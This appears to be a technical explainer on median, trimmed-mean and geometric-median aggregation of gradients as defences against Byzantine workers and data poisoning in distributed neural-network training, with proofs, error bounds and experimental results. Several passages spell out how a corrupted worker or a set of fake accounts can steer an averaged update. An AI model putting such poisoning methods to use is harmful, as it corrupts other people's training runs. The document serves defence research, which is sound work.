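# Median and Geometric-Median Aggregation of Gradients: Robustness to Poisoning and the Information It Discards

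## Why one bad gradient can control an average

Median aggregation is a family of methods for training neural networks when some of the information used in training may be wrong. Training usually averages many gradients, which are lists of proposed corrections to the network. A single extreme gradient can move that average anywhere, so researchers have looked for replacements that a corrupted minority cannot control. The two main ones are the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each entry separately, and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Both discard some of the information in the uncorrupted gradients.

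### Gradients, mini-batches and training steps

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write w for the list and d for its length. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe training as a search for the w that makes the average loss over a set of examples as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's prediction on one example lies from the correct answer. The gradient is the vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. An algorithm called back propagation computes it with the chain rule of calculus. A training step then moves the parameters a little way downhill:

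$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here g_t is the gradient at step t, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Computing the gradient over every example before every step would be slow, so training programs use a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes the usual routine: shuffle the data, cut it into mini-batches, take one step for each, then reshuffle and repeat. The gradient of a mini-batch is the average of its examples' gradients. Batch size can range from one example, which is fast to compute but gives a very noisy gradient, to the whole dataset, which gives the exact gradient but takes the most computation.

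Averaging has a good statistical justification. The gradient of a randomly drawn example is a random vector whose mean is the true gradient. An average of such vectors has the same mean, so it is an unbiased estimate, with no consistent direction to its errors across steps. These errors also shrink as more examples are averaged. *Muon Converges under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves both properties for mini-batches. In the ordinary case where one example's gradient has variance at most σ², its bound for an average of b examples is σ²/b, so using four times as many examples halves the typical error.

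Large training runs average a second time, across workers. A worker is a machine or participant that computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to be combined with the others. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a setup in which a central server sends the current parameters to m workers, each worker returns one vector, and the server combines the m vectors into a single update. The function that combines them is called the aggregation rule, and it is usually the mean. According to its documentation, the standard distributed mode of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, takes the mean of gradients across all processes. Workers can be in different places and have different owners. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) mentions smartphones, companies and hospitals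 that hold their own data.

### How one worker sets the mean

An honest gradient is one that a worker computed correctly from uncorrupted data. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, including one chosen with knowledge of the other workers' vectors. The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle in distributed computing about generals who must agree whether to attack a city even though some are traitors.

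Suppose that workers 1 to m − 1 are honest, that worker m is Byzantine, and that whoever controls it wants the mean to equal some vector u. One line of algebra is enough:

$$g_m = m\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} g_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i = u$$

Blanchard and colleagues prove the result for any weighted sum with all weights non-zero, so weighting the workers unequally does not help. The server could exclude the bad worker by giving it a weight of zero, but would first have to identify that worker.

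An attacker can come close to the target without knowing the other vectors exactly, because an error in estimating their sum shifts the average by only that error divided by m. Since all the honest gradients estimate the same quantity, someone with similar data can guess the sum well. An attacker who only wants to wreck the training run needs no guess, because any enormous vector will do. A server could reject such vectors by checking their length. Exactly reversing the average of 1,000 nearly identical gradients, for example, requires the Byzantine worker to send a vector about 2,000 times as long as an honest one. More careful attacks stay within the normal variation of honest gradients and pass this check.

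The damage does not require malice either. The conference version of the same work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets among the causes of failure. The Byzantine worker is a worst case that covers all of them.

To compare the mean with the median, suppose five honest workers send gradients of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a single parameter. The mean and median are both 1.0. Now suppose a Byzantine worker replaces the one that sent 1.3.

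| Fifth value | Mean of the five | Median of the five | Effect on the update if the server uses the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Normal step |
| −3.7 | 0 | 0.9 | No movement |
| −53.7 | −10 | 0.9 | Ten times too far, in the wrong direction |
| 4,996.3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | A thousand times too far |

Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.0. The attack can still shift the median within that range, but the honest workers' values determine the range's endpoints.

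The mean and the median respond differently to a bad value because they minimise different quantities, as Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024) explain in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the inputs, while the median minimises the total distance. Squaring makes an input pull harder on the mean the further away it lies. Every input pulls equally hard on the median, which settles where as many inputs pull up as pull down, so moving the bad value from −3.7 to −53.7 leaves the median unchanged.

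Rules that use squared distance can be vulnerable even if they do no averaging. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two Byzantine workers can defeat a rule that selects the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others. One sends a remote vector, which shifts the mean of all the vectors, and the other sends exactly that shifted mean, which the rule is certain to select. With three honest values of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the pair could send 1,000 and 250.65, and the rule would select 250.65. The median of the same five numbers is 1.0.

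### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this sort of fragility by the breakdown point. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the standard definition for a finite sample of m values as k/m, where k is the smallest number of values that someone must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/m. Adding workers therefore makes the mean more fragile by this measure, because one bad worker is still enough but is a smaller share of the total. For the median, k is about m/2, so the breakdown point is about one half. In the example above, three of the five workers would have to be corrupted to move the median arbitrarily far.

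Davies and Gather prove that one half is also roughly the highest possible breakdown point for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one for which adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the output. Suppose half of the values in a sample are an exact copy of the other half, shifted by a long distance. It is impossible to tell from the values which half is the original, so the estimate must be far from at least one half. Rules that are not translation equivariant can exceed this limit. One that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, but it would never train a network. A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage from a minority, but it does not determine how far a minority can still move the estimate, or how accurate the estimate is when no inputs are corrupted.

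Published breakdown points differ slightly because some authors report the largest share of corrupted data that an estimate can withstand, rather than the smallest share that ruins it. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the first definition, so they give 0 for the mean and just under one half for the median.

### Invented vectors and poisoned data

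The algebra above concerns a worker that makes up its vector. An attacker can also poison the training data by altering or inserting examples, while the training system or worker still computes their gradients correctly.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares workers that send invented gradients with participants that train on poisoned data. A worker that invents gradients can adapt to what it sees at each step, which makes it more dangerous in principle but also more likely to arouse suspicion. A participant with poisoned data can hand over the entire dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. Data poisoning can also affect systems that have no outside workers, such as a recommender system that learns from what its users view, like and share. The platform computes all the gradients itself,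 so a hostile account supplies only data.

The poisoner has less freedom, because it can only contribute gradients that some possible example would produce. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, note that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network. In their experiments, poisoned images did less harm overall than invented gradients, but they could still reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing, in one case with only 1% of the points poisoned. The experiments let the attacker recompute the images at every step, which is a generous assumption because most poisoners insert their examples only once.

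### Across workers, within a batch, across time

A median needs a collection of vectors, and training offers three. The choice matters because it decides what counts as one corrupted input.

The first collection contains the vectors from m workers, each an average over b examples. Taking the median of these vectors limits the influence of a worker that crashes, malfunctions or deliberately sends false vectors. It protects much less against poisoned examples scattered evenly over all the workers, because each worker's average is then slightly contaminated, leaving no majority of clean vectors.

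A median can also combine gradients within a single mini-batch. *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent* (Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the mean with a geometric median because one grossly corrupted example can lead ordinary training to an arbitrarily poor result. Taking the median over individual examples requires computing and storing a separate gradient for each. The median of means needs less computation and memory. It divides the batch into m groups of b examples, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the median of the m averages. *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) uses a similar method, computing one gradient per group and stepping along the one closest to all the others. Grouping lowers the number of bad examples the method can tolerate, because one bad example is enough to corrupt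 a group's average. If 1,000 examples form 100 groups of ten, then 50 bad examples in 50 different groups, 5% of the data, corrupt half of the inputs to the median.

The remaining option is to take the median over time. Schaipp and colleagues keep a running estimate of the median from the gradients of successive steps, which requires only one gradient per step. They show that several forms of clipping, the common practice of shortening any gradient above a fixed length, amount to such an estimate. But the parameters change between steps, so the gradients no longer estimate quite the same thing.

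### El Mhamdi's case for replacing averages

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who co-authored the one-worker result, explained the argument in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). His example was a video platform that learns from its users' behaviour and averages the resulting gradients. He suggested that a dozen people could build up about 20 accounts by hand, make them unusually active and influential on one subject, such as vaccines, and so pull the recommendations their way. He compared the effect to a billionaire walking into a room of poorly paid academics, which greatly raises the average income but barely changes the median.

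The comparison depends on those accounts producing very large gradients. For 20 accounts to cancel 10,000 ordinary ones pushing in the opposite direction, each must produce a gradient about 500 times as large. El Mhamdi thought that early comments, replies and follow-up videos could amplify an account's influence, but he acknowledged that outsiders do not know how the platforms weigh these signals. If size is the whole problem, clipping each account's contribution would remove most of it without a median. His case is stronger as a general argument that averaging has no built-in limit on how much a few participants can change the result.

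He also conceded that robust rules rely on an honest majority, and that the people who choose to post about vaccines may not provide one. He suggested combining these rules with measures of reputation, so that recognised medical institutions would count for more.

El Mhamdi said "Safety never comes for free" about a different method from the plain median, designed for workers that report at different times. Each worker also reports how quickly its gradient is changing, and the server discards the workers with the highest and lowest rates, for instance the top and bottom 30%. Some of the discarded workers will be honest, so training slows down. El Mhamdi put the resulting speed at (m − f)/m of the ordinary speed, where m is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers to guard against. That is two thirds of the ordinary speed if a third of the workers are Byzantine, and practically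 full speed if 20 accounts among two billion are rogue.

The second figure depends on the assumption that platforms can stop anyone from creating fake accounts in bulk, as El Mhamdi believed they could. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If it missed even a small fraction of fake accounts at that volume, far more than 20 would remain.

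## The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each parameter's m values separately. If m is even, the median is usually the midpoint of the two central values.

Suppose five workers send gradients for a model with only three parameters, and worker 5 is Byzantine.

| Vector | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Worker 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
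| Worker 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Worker 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Worker 5 (Byzantine) | −50 | 0.25 | 90 |
| Mean of the four honest workers | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Mean of all five | −9.2 | 0.25 | 17.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median of all five | 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.4 |

The first entry of the median is 0.9, the third of the sorted values −50, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The other two entries are 0.25 and −0.4. The median is close to the honest mean, while the mean of all five gradients has the wrong sign in two of its three entries. Each entry of the median comes from a different worker. The second comes from the Byzantine worker, but this does no harm because 0.25 is well within the range of the honest values.

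### Each entry lies between two honest values

If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, every entry of the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values in that coordinate. At least half of any set of values are at or above their median. If the median were larger than every honest value, all the values at or above it would come from Byzantine workers, so at least half of the workers would be Byzantine, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument in reverse rules out a median below every honest value.

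Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, call this property box validity. The output must lie inside the d-dimensional box formed by the honest gradients' ranges in each coordinate. This box can be much larger than the region the honest gradients occupy. Its sides are also parallel to the axes, so the result depends on the choice of axes.

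If three honest workers send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values in each coordinate are zero. An update using this median would leave the model unchanged. Rotating the axes to point along (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), taking the median in the new coordinates, and rotating back gives (½, ½, 0). The coordinate-wise median therefore depends on the choice of axes, while the mean is the same in both systems.

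The coordinate-wise median minimises the total Manhattan distance to the inputs, as Cambus and colleagues point out. Manhattan distance is the length of a route that runs only parallel to the axes, so rotating the axes changes the distance and can change the median. Stretching a single axis keeps the values along it in the same order, so the median is stretched with them. In a neural network, each axis is a parameter, and there is no general reason to expect these axes to be the best directions for separating honest vectors from corrupted ones.

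### Gradient descent with a median

Box validity limits the damage, but it does not determine how close the median comes to the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how close it comes when all workers' data come from the same distribution. The paper's algorithm is ordinary distributed training with the coordinate-wise median in place of the mean. Each honest worker uses the same b examples in every round. If a step takes the parameters out of a permitted region, the server moves them to the nearest point inside.

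Earlier proofs could show only that the median was about as accurate as one honest worker's vector, whose error shrinks as 1/√b. On that basis, extra workers would bring no gain in accuracy. Yin and colleagues improved the result by using the fact that averages of many examples are nearly normally distributed. Consider one coordinate, in which the true gradient is μ and the gradients of single examples have standard deviation σ. For fixed parameters, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2t),

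$$|\text{median}-\mu| \;\le\; C\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt b}\left(\frac{f}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{t}{m-f}}+0.4748\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt b}\right)$$

Here γ is the absolute skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³. The constant C is about 4 if the bracket is at most one third. The bracket limits how far the median can be from the middle of the honest distribution, measured as a share of the honest values. The factor σ/√b, which is the standard deviation of one honest worker's average, turns that share into a distance. Multiplying out and dropping constants gives the error rate

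$$\frac{f}{m\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{bm}}+\frac{1}{b}$$

The first term is the effect of the Byzantine workers, who can shift the median only by changing which honest values are in the middle. For example, two Byzantine workers out of 40 can move it by one place in the sorted list of honest values. For normally distributed averages, that is about 0.07 of an honest worker's standard deviation.

The term 1/√(bm) is the ordinary sampling error of a dataset with bm examples, which would remain even if every worker were honest. It equals the first term when f = √m, so with 100 workers, ten Byzantine ones add an error of roughly the same order as the sampling error.

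The 1/b term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This term exceeds the sampling error when b is smaller than m.

The main theorem carries this error through a whole training run. It covers a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point w*. If λ measures the least curvature of the bowl and L the greatest, then after T steps with learning rate 1/L,

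$$\|w_T-w^*\| \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^{T}\|w_0-w^*\|+\frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta$$

The distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor at each step until the remaining error is of the order of Δ, the error in the aggregated gradient. More steps cannot remove this remaining error, because the median may be wrong by Δ at every step.

For neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches some point where the true gradient's length is at most √2Δ. Such a point may be a saddle, where the loss still falls in some directions. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that Byzantine workers can keep training near a saddle by making the saddle look like a minimum, even if the server uses a robust rule. The paper's remedy is to add random perturbations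 to the parameters, large enough to outweigh the attackers' influence.

### What no aggregation rule can avoid

No aggregation rule can avoid the first two terms of the error rate. Yin and colleagues prove this using the problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution when each worker is Byzantine with probability f/m.

If two normal distributions have means that differ by about 2(f/m)σ/√b, the batches of b examples that honest workers would draw from them overlap almost completely. The Byzantine workers can supply the batches that are missing from one distribution but present in the other, so the server receives the same mixture in both cases. Any rule must then give the same answer for both, and in at least one case that answer is wrong by at least half the gap, which is the first term. The second term is the standard limit on what anyone can learn from bm examples.

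The lower bound has no 1/b term, so the median achieves the best possible rate, up to constants and logarithms, only when b is at least about as large as m. In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024) think it quite likely that practical systems will have fewer examples per worker than workers (b < m). This is plausible when the workers are millions of phones, but much less so when they are a few dozen hospitals.

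### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem requires the absolute skewness of every entry of the gradient to stay below some number S. This limits extreme values as well as asymmetry, because cubing weights large deviations heavily. Absolute skewness is never less than 1, and it is about 1.6 for a normal distribution. The 1/b term therefore stays in the bound even for symmetric gradients, whose mean and median are equal.

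Yin and colleagues show that S is at most 480 for a linear regression with random ±1 features, regardless of the number of parameters. This bound is loose, and if S were 480, the theorem would require more than 200,000 examples per worker.

A more serious restriction is the number of workers. The theorem assumes that

$$\frac{f}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ell}{m-f}}+0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt b} \;<\; \frac12$$

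where ℓ is a logarithmic factor. The number of honest workers must therefore exceed 4dℓ. A basic classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images of the ten digits has 7,850 parameters, so even with ℓ = 1 it would need more than 31,000 workers. No large neural network comes close to meeting this condition.

The requirement is this strict because the workers reuse the same examples in every round. The parameters therefore come to depend on those examples, so the proof must hold for every possible w at once. If honest workers drew fresh examples each round, the single-coordinate bound would apply directly, and the number of workers would need to grow only with the logarithm of d.

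### The trimmed mean

The same paper analyses the trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median. In each coordinate, it removes a fixed share β of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. In the five-worker example with β = 1/5, the first entry is the average of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The full result is (0.93, 0.25, −0.43), which is slightly closer to the honest mean than the median is.

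If β is at least f/m, any corrupted value that survives the trimming lies between two honest values. The proof then bounds the error in each coordinate by

$$\frac{t+3\beta s}{1-2\beta}$$

where t is the error of the honest workers' average and s is the largest error of any single honest worker. As β approaches zero the rule becomes the ordinary mean, so there is no separate 1/b term.

| | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
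|---|---|---|
| Error rate | f/(m√b) + 1/√(bm) + 1/b | β/√b + 1/√(bm) |
| Condition on the gradients | Bounded absolute skewness | Extreme values become exponentially rare |
| Needs an upper bound on f/m | No | Yes |

The trimmed mean matches the lower bound even when each worker has only a few examples, provided that β is not much larger than f/m. However, it needs gradients with thinner tails than the median does, and the user has to choose β. If β is too small, corrupted values can remain after trimming and move the result any distance. If β is too large, the rule discards honest values unnecessarily, and at the largest possible β only the median is left.

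### Experiments from 2018 and 2025

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, dividing its 60,000 training images equally among the workers. In the first two experiments, the corrupted workers replaced each label y with 9 − y, so that a 1 became an 8, and then computed their gradients correctly. In the third, each worker trained a model to completion on its own data, and the server combined the finished models in one round. The corrupted worker in this experiment used random labels.

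| Experiment | Workers (corrupted) | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | Not tested |

In the first experiment, the median recovered almost all the lost accuracy. With the neural network, it recovered 10.1 of the 17 points lost, while the trimmed mean recovered 13.4. One likely reason is that, with ten workers, the trimmed mean averaged eight values in each coordinate and the median only the middle two. Yin and colleagues did not run the median without an attack, so the results don't show how much of the remaining loss came from the corrupted worker and how much from the median discarding information from honest workers. The attack was mild because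 the corrupted workers did not choose their vectors to defeat the rule.

A more recent comparison by Cambus and colleagues found a smaller gap. They trained image classifiers with ten workers, one of which reversed the sign of its gradient. Before aggregating, the server applied one of two filters. One kept the subset of vectors that lay closest together, and the other confined the output to a box that excluded extreme values. With data spread evenly over the workers, the mean and median versions all reached about 91% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the mean reached 67% and the median 65%. The filters may already have neutralised the attacker, so that the median added little protection and slightly lowered accuracy.

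The median did better when there was no server and the workers exchanged gradients directly. Both versions that used the mean failed to produce a working model on MNIST, while the median with the closest-subset filter reached 77% accuracy. The median with the box filter was unstable.

### The number of parameters and the factor √d

If Byzantine workers shift each of the d entries by s, the whole vector moves by s√d. The rates above leave out this factor of √d, but Yin and colleagues include it in their 2019 paper. For the median, the part of the error due to Byzantine workers is of order f√d/(m√b), while the corresponding term in their lower bound for any rule is f/(m√b). With a million parameters, the two differ by a factor of 1,000. Their analysis gives the trimmed mean a factor of d instead of √d.

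More elaborate methods that repeatedly remove suspected outliers avoid this growth, but Zhao and colleagues note that the running time of these methods increases faster than linearly with the number of workers.

The comparison looks different relative to the spread of the honest gradients, which also grows as √d when every entry has similar variance. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, measure an aggregation rule in this way. They define a coefficient κ such that the distance from the rule's output to the honest mean is at most κ times the average distance of the honest gradients from that mean. For the coordinate-wise median they prove

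$$\kappa = 2\sqrt d\left(1+\frac{f}{m-2f}\right)$$

The paper obtains the same expression for the geometric median without the factor of √d, which it describes as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules.

The factor comes from the last step of their proof. In one dimension the two medians are the same, so each coordinate satisfies the bound with κ₀ = 2(1 + f/(m − 2f)). Bolatov and colleagues add up the d bounds, which gives a result in Manhattan distance, and converting this to ordinary distance costs up to √d. Squaring the bounds before adding them avoids the conversion. Write ĝ for the median, ḡ for the honest mean and |v| for the vector v with every entry made positive. Then, with sums over the honest workers,

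$$\|\hat g-\bar g\| \;\le\; \kappa_0\left\|\frac{1}{m-f}\sum_i |g_i-\bar g|\right\| \;\le\; \frac{\kappa_0}{m-f}\sum_i\|g_i-\bar g\|$$

The second inequality holds because the length of an average is never more than the average of the lengths. So the bound doesn't need √d, and both medians satisfy it with the same constant. The √d in the 2019 rate remains because it compares the error with a lower bound that does not grow with d.

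An experiment by Bolatov and colleagues also shows no sign of a large penalty. They trained a small language model with about 400,000 parameters, for which √d is about 630, on Shakespeare's text, using 20 workers of which three were Byzantine. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters that remain plausible under the model's prediction, so lower is better. Under three attacks, their training method reached 10.34, 10.08 and 10.66 with a coordinate-wise rule, and 10.22, 10.09 and 10.59 with the geometric median. In both cases the server first replaced each vector with an average of its nearest neighbours, which probably narrowed any difference between the rules.

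### Sorting and voting

Sorting m numbers takes about m log₂ m comparisons, or roughly 200 for 40 workers, while computing their mean takes 39 additions. Selection algorithms can find the median without sorting the whole list, in time proportional to m. The computation is therefore manageable, and it is easy to divide among machines because each coordinate's median is computed independently.

Memory is the bigger problem. A server can compute a mean by adding each vector to a running total as it arrives, but to compute an exact median it must have all m values of a coordinate at once. With 40 workers and a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing every vector takes 160 gigabytes, while the running total takes four.

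Workers can reduce the storage and communication by sending only the sign of each entry, as +1 or −1. The server then takes a majority vote in each coordinate. This vote is a coordinate-wise median because, if m is odd, the middle value of a sorted list of −1s and +1s is whichever appears more often. It also equals the sign of the median of the original gradients, because that median is positive exactly when more than half of the values are.

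In the five-worker example, the votes for the three entries are four to one for +1, unanimous for +1 and four to one for −1, matching the signs of the medians 0.9, 0.25 and −0.4. The Byzantine worker's −50 and 90 each count as one vote. Sending one bit instead of a 32-bit number cuts communication by a factor of 32, but the server no longer receives the information needed to compute the median's size, so every parameter moves by the same amount. When m is even, the vote can tie, and the median of the signs is then zero even if the median of the original values is not.

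## The geometric median

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in d-dimensional space instead of a list of d separate numbers. It is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the m vectors:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z-g_i\|$$

Several points can tie for the minimum only if all the vectors lie on one line. Rotating the axes does not change Euclidean distances, so it does not change which point is the median. Pierre de Fermat posed the problem of finding the geometric median of three points in the early 1600s, according to Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016) in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*.

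### Why distance adds no influence

If z moves a short way straight towards g_i, its distance to g_i falls by the length of the move, whether g_i is near or far. The slope of each distance is therefore a vector of length one. At the minimum these slopes cancel, so if the median does not coincide with an input,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{g_i-\hat g}{\|g_i-\hat g\|}=0$$

The mean ḡ satisfies the same condition without dividing each difference by its length, Σ(g_i − ḡ) = 0, so more distant inputs pull harder on it. If a Byzantine worker moves its vector a thousand times further from the geometric median in the same direction, the median does not change.

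If the median coincides with one of the inputs, the unit vectors from it towards the other inputs add up to a vector of length at most one. For example, when three inputs form a triangle with an angle of 120 degrees or more, the median is the corner at that angle.

The balance condition also shows why a minority cannot move the median arbitrarily far from the honest gradients. The unit vectors towards f Byzantine inputs have a sum of length at most f. From a point very far from the honest gradients, the m − f honest unit vectors point in nearly the same direction, so their sum has length close to m − f. If f is less than half of m, the Byzantine vectors cannot cancel them. The breakdown point is therefore about one half, as it is for the coordinate-wise median.

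### Three vectors, two medians

In the earlier example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) was the zero vector. It lies outside the triangle with those three corners, because the entries of every point in the triangle sum to one. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The unit vectors from that point toward the corners are 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero. The total distance to the corners is 2.45, compared with 3 from the zero vector.

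The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of its inputs. For any point outside the hull, the nearest point inside is closer to every input, so the outside point cannot minimize the sum of distances. But the Byzantine vectors help determine the hull, and the geometric median lacks the box validity of the coordinate-wise median. Suppose two honest workers send (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a Byzantine worker sends (0.5, 1000). The coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0), which equals the honest mean. The geometric median is about (0.5, 0.29), even though both honest workers sent zero for the second entry.

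### A bound on the distance from the honest mean

The constant κ₀ from the previous section limits this kind of error. Bolatov and colleagues derive it using only the triangle inequality. Let ḡ now be the mean of the m − f honest gradients, D the distance from the geometric median to ḡ, and r_i the distance from worker i's vector to ḡ.

1. For an honest worker, the triangle inequality gives ‖ĝ − g_i‖ ≥ D − r_i.
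2. For a Byzantine worker, it also gives ‖ĝ − g_i‖ ≥ r_i − D.
3. Adding these inequalities over all m workers shows that the median's total distance to the inputs is at least (m − 2f)D, minus the sum of the honest r_i, plus the sum of the Byzantine r_i.
4. The median has the smallest total distance of any point, so its total is no more than that of ḡ, which is the sum of all the r_i.
5. Comparing the two totals, the Byzantine r_i cancel, leaving (m − 2f)D no larger than twice the sum of the honest r_i.

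Dividing by m − 2f gives

$$\|\hat g-\bar g\|\;\le\;\frac{2(m-f)}{m-2f}\cdot\frac{1}{m-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|$$

With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the factor is 2 × 8/6 = 8/3, so the geometric median is at most 2.67 times as far from the honest mean as the honest gradients are on average. The factor rises to 3.5 with three Byzantine workers and 6 with four.

When f = 0, the factor is still 2, even though the ordinary mean would have no error. A different argument reduces the factor to 1 in this case. The distance from ĝ to the mean of the inputs is at most the average distance from ĝ to the inputs, which is at most the average distance from the mean to the inputs. A factor of 1 is nearly the best possible. For example, if 51 workers send 0 and 50 send 1, the median is 0, the mean is 0.495, and the average distance from the mean is 0.500.

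No other rule can reduce the factor to zero when some workers may be Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) shows this with an example in which m − f workers send zero and f workers send the same remote vector p. If the workers sending p are Byzantine, the honest gradients are all zero, so the rule must return zero. But the workers sending p might be honest, and f of those sending zero Byzantine. The honest mean is then fp/(m − f), but the rule receives the same inputs and still returns zero. Dividing this error by the average distance of the honest gradients from their mean gives (m − f)/(2(m − 2f)), so the factor must be at least that large. This lower bound is a quarter of the geometric median's factor and equals 2/3 in the ten-worker case.

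The factor of 8/3 is also pessimistic when the honest gradients all lie at similar distances from their mean. Suppose they lie within a distance r of some point c, and the median is at a distance D > r from c. Each honest unit vector then has a component of at least √(1 − r²/D²) in the direction of c, and the Byzantine unit vectors can offset a total of at most f. The balance condition therefore gives

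$$D\;\le\;\frac{m-f}{\sqrt{m(m-2f)}}\;r$$

With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, this is only 1.03r. Both bounds depend on the spread of the honest gradients, which can be large compared with the gradient the server is trying to estimate. The update is guaranteed to point less than 90 degrees away from the honest mean only if the error is smaller than the length of that mean. Under the 8/3 bound, this requires the average spread to be less than three eighths of that length, but gradients from small batches can be much noisier.

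### Weiszfeld's iteration

In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli found a ruler-and-compass construction for the geometric median of three points, but it does not extend to more points. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that no general formula using arithmetic and roots exists even for five points. Programs therefore approximate the geometric median.

The most widely used method is Weiszfeld's, from 1937. Rearranging the balance condition shows that the median is a weighted average of the inputs, with each weight equal to one over the distance from the median. The distances are unknown until the median is known, so the method starts with a guess z_0 and repeats

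$$z_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\|z_t-g_i\|}$$

The total distance never rises from one iteration to the next. For any positive ρ, a distance r is at most r²/(2ρ) + ρ/2, with equality when r = ρ. Setting each ρ to the corresponding distance from z_t and summing the bounds gives a quadratic function that equals the total distance at z_t and is at least as large elsewhere. The next iterate, z_{t+1}, minimizes this function.

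As Cohen and colleagues note, the method can converge very slowly or not at all. If an iterate lands exactly on an input, the weight for that input requires division by zero. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, analyse a version that avoids this by using

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\max(\nu,\ \|z_t-g_i\|)}$$

where ν is a small number such as 10⁻⁶. This is equivalent to replacing any distance r below ν with r²/(2ν) + ν/2, which changes it by at most ν/2. Their proof allows for slow convergence, but in their experiments three to five iterations gave a good solution.

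The table shows Weiszfeld's iteration applied to the five-worker example from the previous section, in which the honest mean is (1.0, 0.25, −0.5) and the Byzantine worker sends (−50, 0.25, 90).

| | Starting from the mean | Starting from the coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−9.20, 0.25, 17.60) | (0.90, 0.25, −0.40) |
| After one iteration | (−2.00, 0.25, 4.82) | (0.94, 0.27, −0.42) |
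| After two iterations | (0.21, 0.25, 0.90) | (0.96, 0.26, −0.44) |
| Limit | (0.98, 0.24, −0.46) | (0.98, 0.24, −0.46) |

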